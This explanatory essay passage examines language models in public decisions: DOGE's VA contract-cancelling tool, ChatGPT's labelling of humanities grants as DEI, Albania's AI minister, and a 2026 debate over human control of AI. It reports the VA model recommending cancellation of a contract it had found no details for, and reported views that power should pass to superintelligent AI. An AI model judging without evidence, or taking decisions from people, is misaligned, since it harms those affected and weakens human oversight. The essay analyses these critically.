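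Funders have been more cautious about letting reviewers use AI on their own. In 2023, NIH prohibited reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly because uploading an application to an outside service breaks confidentiality. Running a model on the funder's own computers, as in the UKRI study, avoids that problem.

UKRI designs the process and chooses the reviewers, but it largely leaves the outcome to academics. Thelwall and colleagues point out that if models replace reviewers, responsibility for the outcome moves to the funder, which would need to watch for bias and for applicants who tailor their proposals to score well with the model. They suggest that a model might replace one reviewer at the first stage, or that a funder might use a model alone for grants too small to justify the experts' time.

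## Decisions handed to a language model: United States contracts and grants

The British and Swedish studies tested language models on applications that funders had already judged. In 2025, American officials used language models to help choose which active contracts and grants to cancel. Both cases below involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created that January and that Elon Musk ran at the time. One concerned contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. The other concerned grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship.

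### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025, an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, started at the VA for DOGE on 17 March and finished the first version of a tool for the review the next day, using AI to write some of the code. He had founded a small e-commerce company but had never worked in government or health care. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool flagged, and interviewed Lavingia for an investigation published that June.

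The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the supplier and the total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without.

Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it would be closer to 1,700. The opening pages of a government contract contain little more than a summary. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it, although OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text.

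### What the instructions asked for

Lavingia gave the model its instructions in a *prompt*, text sent with every contract. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes much of the wording. The prompt sorted contracts by how far removed they were from patient care. Level 0 was direct care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was consultants whose work the VA couldn't do itself. The model was to keep both levels and mark everything further removed as munchable, along with services that employees could easily take over and anything related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The prompt didn't define DEI, explain how the VA works or say which contracts federal law requires.

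The prompt also contained contradictory instructions. The model was supposed to keep contracts for maintaining critical medical equipment but cancel those for "healthcare technology management", which is largely what hospitals call looking after medical equipment.

The assumption that VA employees could take over contractors' work was a policy mistake, so a more capable model would have applied it too, perhaps more thoroughly. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because they covered jobs on a list of work the VA could supposedly bring in-house. But the VA had a hiring freeze, and officials were aiming to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff. Lavingia acknowledged that outside firms might do some of these jobs better.

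The prompt eventually included three corrections "based on past analysis errors", each an instruction to flag something the model had not flagged before. Lavingia thought a colleague at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found no corrections for contracts the model had flagged wrongly. If people correct a tool only when it flags too little, it will flag more contracts with each revision, whether or not it gets better at telling useful contracts from wasteful ones.

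### Faults of the model and faults of the design

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The errors that ProPublica and its experts found had different causes:

| What happened | Main cause | Would a better model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each | It picked up the wrong number, or read an outdated version of the contract | Often, but looking up the values would have been safer |
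| It flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services" | It didn't follow a long list of exemptions in the prompt | Probably |
| It flagged internet service for VA offices | The prompt told it to cancel work several layers removed from patient care | Only by overriding the instruction |
| It flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients | It had found none of the contract's details | Perhaps, if it had the whole contract |

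Some of the 1,100 contracts valued at $34 million each were worth as little as $35,000. Together, the incorrect values came to about $37 billion. Accurate figures were available in USASpending, a public database, and sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated number. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values. Because the model judged each contract from its text in a separate step, a wrong value would not necessarily have changed whether the model flagged the contract, but it could have misled an official about where to find the largest savings.

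The ceiling lift contract is more worrying. In the first step, the model wrote "not found" for every detail. In the second, it answered that without evidence of direct clinical support, the contract met the criteria for cancellation. The published instructions let the model answer "N/A" for changes to existing contracts but gave it no way to report that it had too little information to judge. Missing information therefore counted against the supplier. Sending such contracts to a person unmarked would have taken only the time to read them.

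### How people reviewed the list

Lavingia says he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that the VA ended no contract "without human review". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. He said the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan. He called the review a "commonsense precedent" for checking whether each contract was a good use of public money. By this account, the model helped decide which contracts officials looked at first, and people decided which to cancel.

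There is little public evidence of how careful those people were. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defence to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Nobody has shown that the same limits applied to the contracts on Lavingia's list, but a reviewer working under them could hardly have corrected the mistakes of a model that had seen only the first few pages of a contract.

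The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found that these included at least two dozen the tool had flagged, such as one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments and one to analyse blood samples for research. The overlap could be much larger, because the VA had refused to give Congress the details. Officials might have chosen the same contracts without the tool, so the overlap doesn't establish that the tool caused any particular cancellation.

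Outsiders could see more of the prompt than of the review. In late March 2025, Lavingia published the script on the code-sharing site GitHub, with Musk's approval. Some contractors then wrote to him asking why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them. Open code is one of Buterin's conditions for credible neutrality, and here it let suppliers and reporters find specific faults. But the code didn't show suppliers which official had agreed with the model, or what argument would change that official's mind. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he talked to a magazine about his work.

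ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's "stonewalling" gave no reason to be confident that anyone had checked whether the cancelled contracts were wasteful.

### The case for using a model

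Lavingia mainly argued that there wasn't enough time, saying that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. The VA counts 76,000 contracts, and spending an hour on each would occupy about 430 people full-time for a month. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the VA's employees, so a review by hand was possible in principle, although most VA employees know little about procurement and have other work to do.

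The model would cost far less than the human reviewers. If it reads about 4,000 *tokens* (fragments of words) each time, including the instructions, reading 76,000 contracts twice would take about 600 million tokens and cost about $600 at a dollar per million. The reviewers would cost $3.8 million at $50 an hour.

A single prompt also applies one standard to every file. The research funders' experience suggests that several hundred reviewers would have disagreed a great deal, and the decision on a contract would have depended partly on who read it. Fatigue and personal acquaintance with a supplier don't affect a model's output. Because Lavingia had to write his standard down, ProPublica's experts could criticise it line by line, which they couldn't have done with the unwritten opinions of 430 officials.

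But when everyone uses the same standard, a mistake in it affects every file. If one official in ten thinks internet service is dispensable, a few contracts for it are at risk and colleagues may notice that something is odd, whereas a prompt that implies this puts all of those contracts at risk. The VA's tool didn't even apply its standard with full consistency, since it flagged the kinds of audits that its prompt exempted.

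Such a tool is probably best used to choose which contracts people should read. Suppose 5% of the 76,000 contracts are wasteful, and a model flags 60% of the wasteful ones and 10% of the useful ones. It flags 9,500 contracts, of which 2,280 are wasteful. Staff could then find more than half of the wasteful contracts by reading an eighth of the files.

The other 7,220 flagged contracts, about three-quarters of the list, would be useful. If reviewers cancel a tenth of these, the VA loses 722. If they are rushed and cancel half, it loses 3,610, which is more than the number of wasteful contracts the model found. The assumed accuracy may be too high, given how poorly models did in the *TASTE* test of research proposals.

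### The humanities grants

In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total. According to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary of the resulting lawsuit by the legal advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, DOGE staff searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", but not for "white" or "heterosexual". They also had ChatGPT identify grants involving DEI, and it labelled projects as DEI because they concerned particular races, ethnicities, religions or genders.

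Suppose two historians study migration to the same city, one through its Mexican families and the other through its English ones. A search for "Immigrant" might find both projects or neither, depending on how the historians described them. A model that treats any mention of an ethnic minority as DEI would pick out the first. The instructions would be at fault if they asked for this classification, or the model if it supplied that definition itself. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a chronology of the court case, supports the first explanation, reporting the plaintiffs' evidence that the prompts specifically flagged grants that mentioned particular races, ethnicities and genders.

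A more accurate model wouldn't have solved the main legal problem. In July 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If the government may not cancel a grant because of the viewpoint it expresses, a model that identifies viewpoints perfectly still helps officials cancel grants for an illegal reason.

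The plaintiffs also argued that the wrong people had made the decision. According to their evidence, the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, left it to two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, telling them "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh used ChatGPT to help them decide. McDonald could only make recommendations, which they rejected. Fox wrote the termination notices and sent them from an unofficial email address.

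On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding, as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reports. The ruling may not be final. The Constitutional Accountability Center says the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, is considering whether the terminations violated the constitutional right to equal protection.

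The government had argued that the court should look only at the NEH's official record of its decision, and in March 2026 it asked McMahon to rule in its favour without a trial. A reasonable general argument for the government's side is that voters elect governments partly to change what public money pays for. An administration that wants to fund different scholarship can write new priorities for future grants. Cancelling existing grants is harder to justify, because the recipients have already won a competition and may have hired people or begun the work.

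### How long it took to get an answer

Unlike the VA's contractors, the NEH's grant recipients had to go to court to find out how officials had chosen which grants to cancel. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the government allegedly refused to search DOGE's records. The court ordered it to hand over the evidence in December 2025, and Judge McMahon repeated the order in February 2026, writing that she was "quite tired" of the disputes. McDonald testified that he had set his Signal messages to delete themselves after a few days, so some of the evidence may be permanently lost. The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for this.

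The documents that did emerge included spreadsheets with ChatGPT's classification of each grant and a "DEI rationale". These rationales would have been far more useful before the grants were cancelled, when recipients could have pointed out that a rationale misdescribed their project or gave an unlawful reason for cancelling it.

In July 2025, McMahon suspended the cancellations and barred the NEH from giving the money to anyone else during the case. She didn't order the NEH to pay, because she believed only a different court could do that. The final ruling came about 13 months after the cancellations. The average grant was about $70,000, which would rarely justify a federal lawsuit by one scholar, so the case depended on organisations that could sue on behalf of many people, including the American Council of Learned Societies and the Modern Language Association.

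### An AI minister

Albania has gone further than the United States in the title it gives an AI system. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella was already an assistant on the government's public services website. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of any human oversight.

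A model can't take a bribe, which is attractive in a country with a long history of corrupt tenders. But a corrupt official could still favour a company when writing the model's instructions, deciding which documents it reads or setting the requirements for bidders. The decree appointing the government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a person is still legally accountable for it. Establishing that Diella has awarded any contract would take a published record of the tenders it assessed, its recommendation in each and the official who signed the award, because its title alone doesn't show this.

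### The argument over who should decide

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much power to give such systems. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

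Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful for driving, where the passenger chooses the destination and can tell whether the car has arrived. It is harder to apply to the VA's tool. The tool's task was to sort contracts into two piles, but the prompt left the model to decide what counted as a necessary consultant or critical equipment, and those are questions about what veterans are owed. A government could delegate many policy decisions this way without ever deciding to let an AI govern.

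On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses. The compact's effect will depend heavily on how it defines oversight. Lavingia says a person reviewed every contract before the VA cancelled it. If so, a rule that required only human review would have allowed all of the cancellations.
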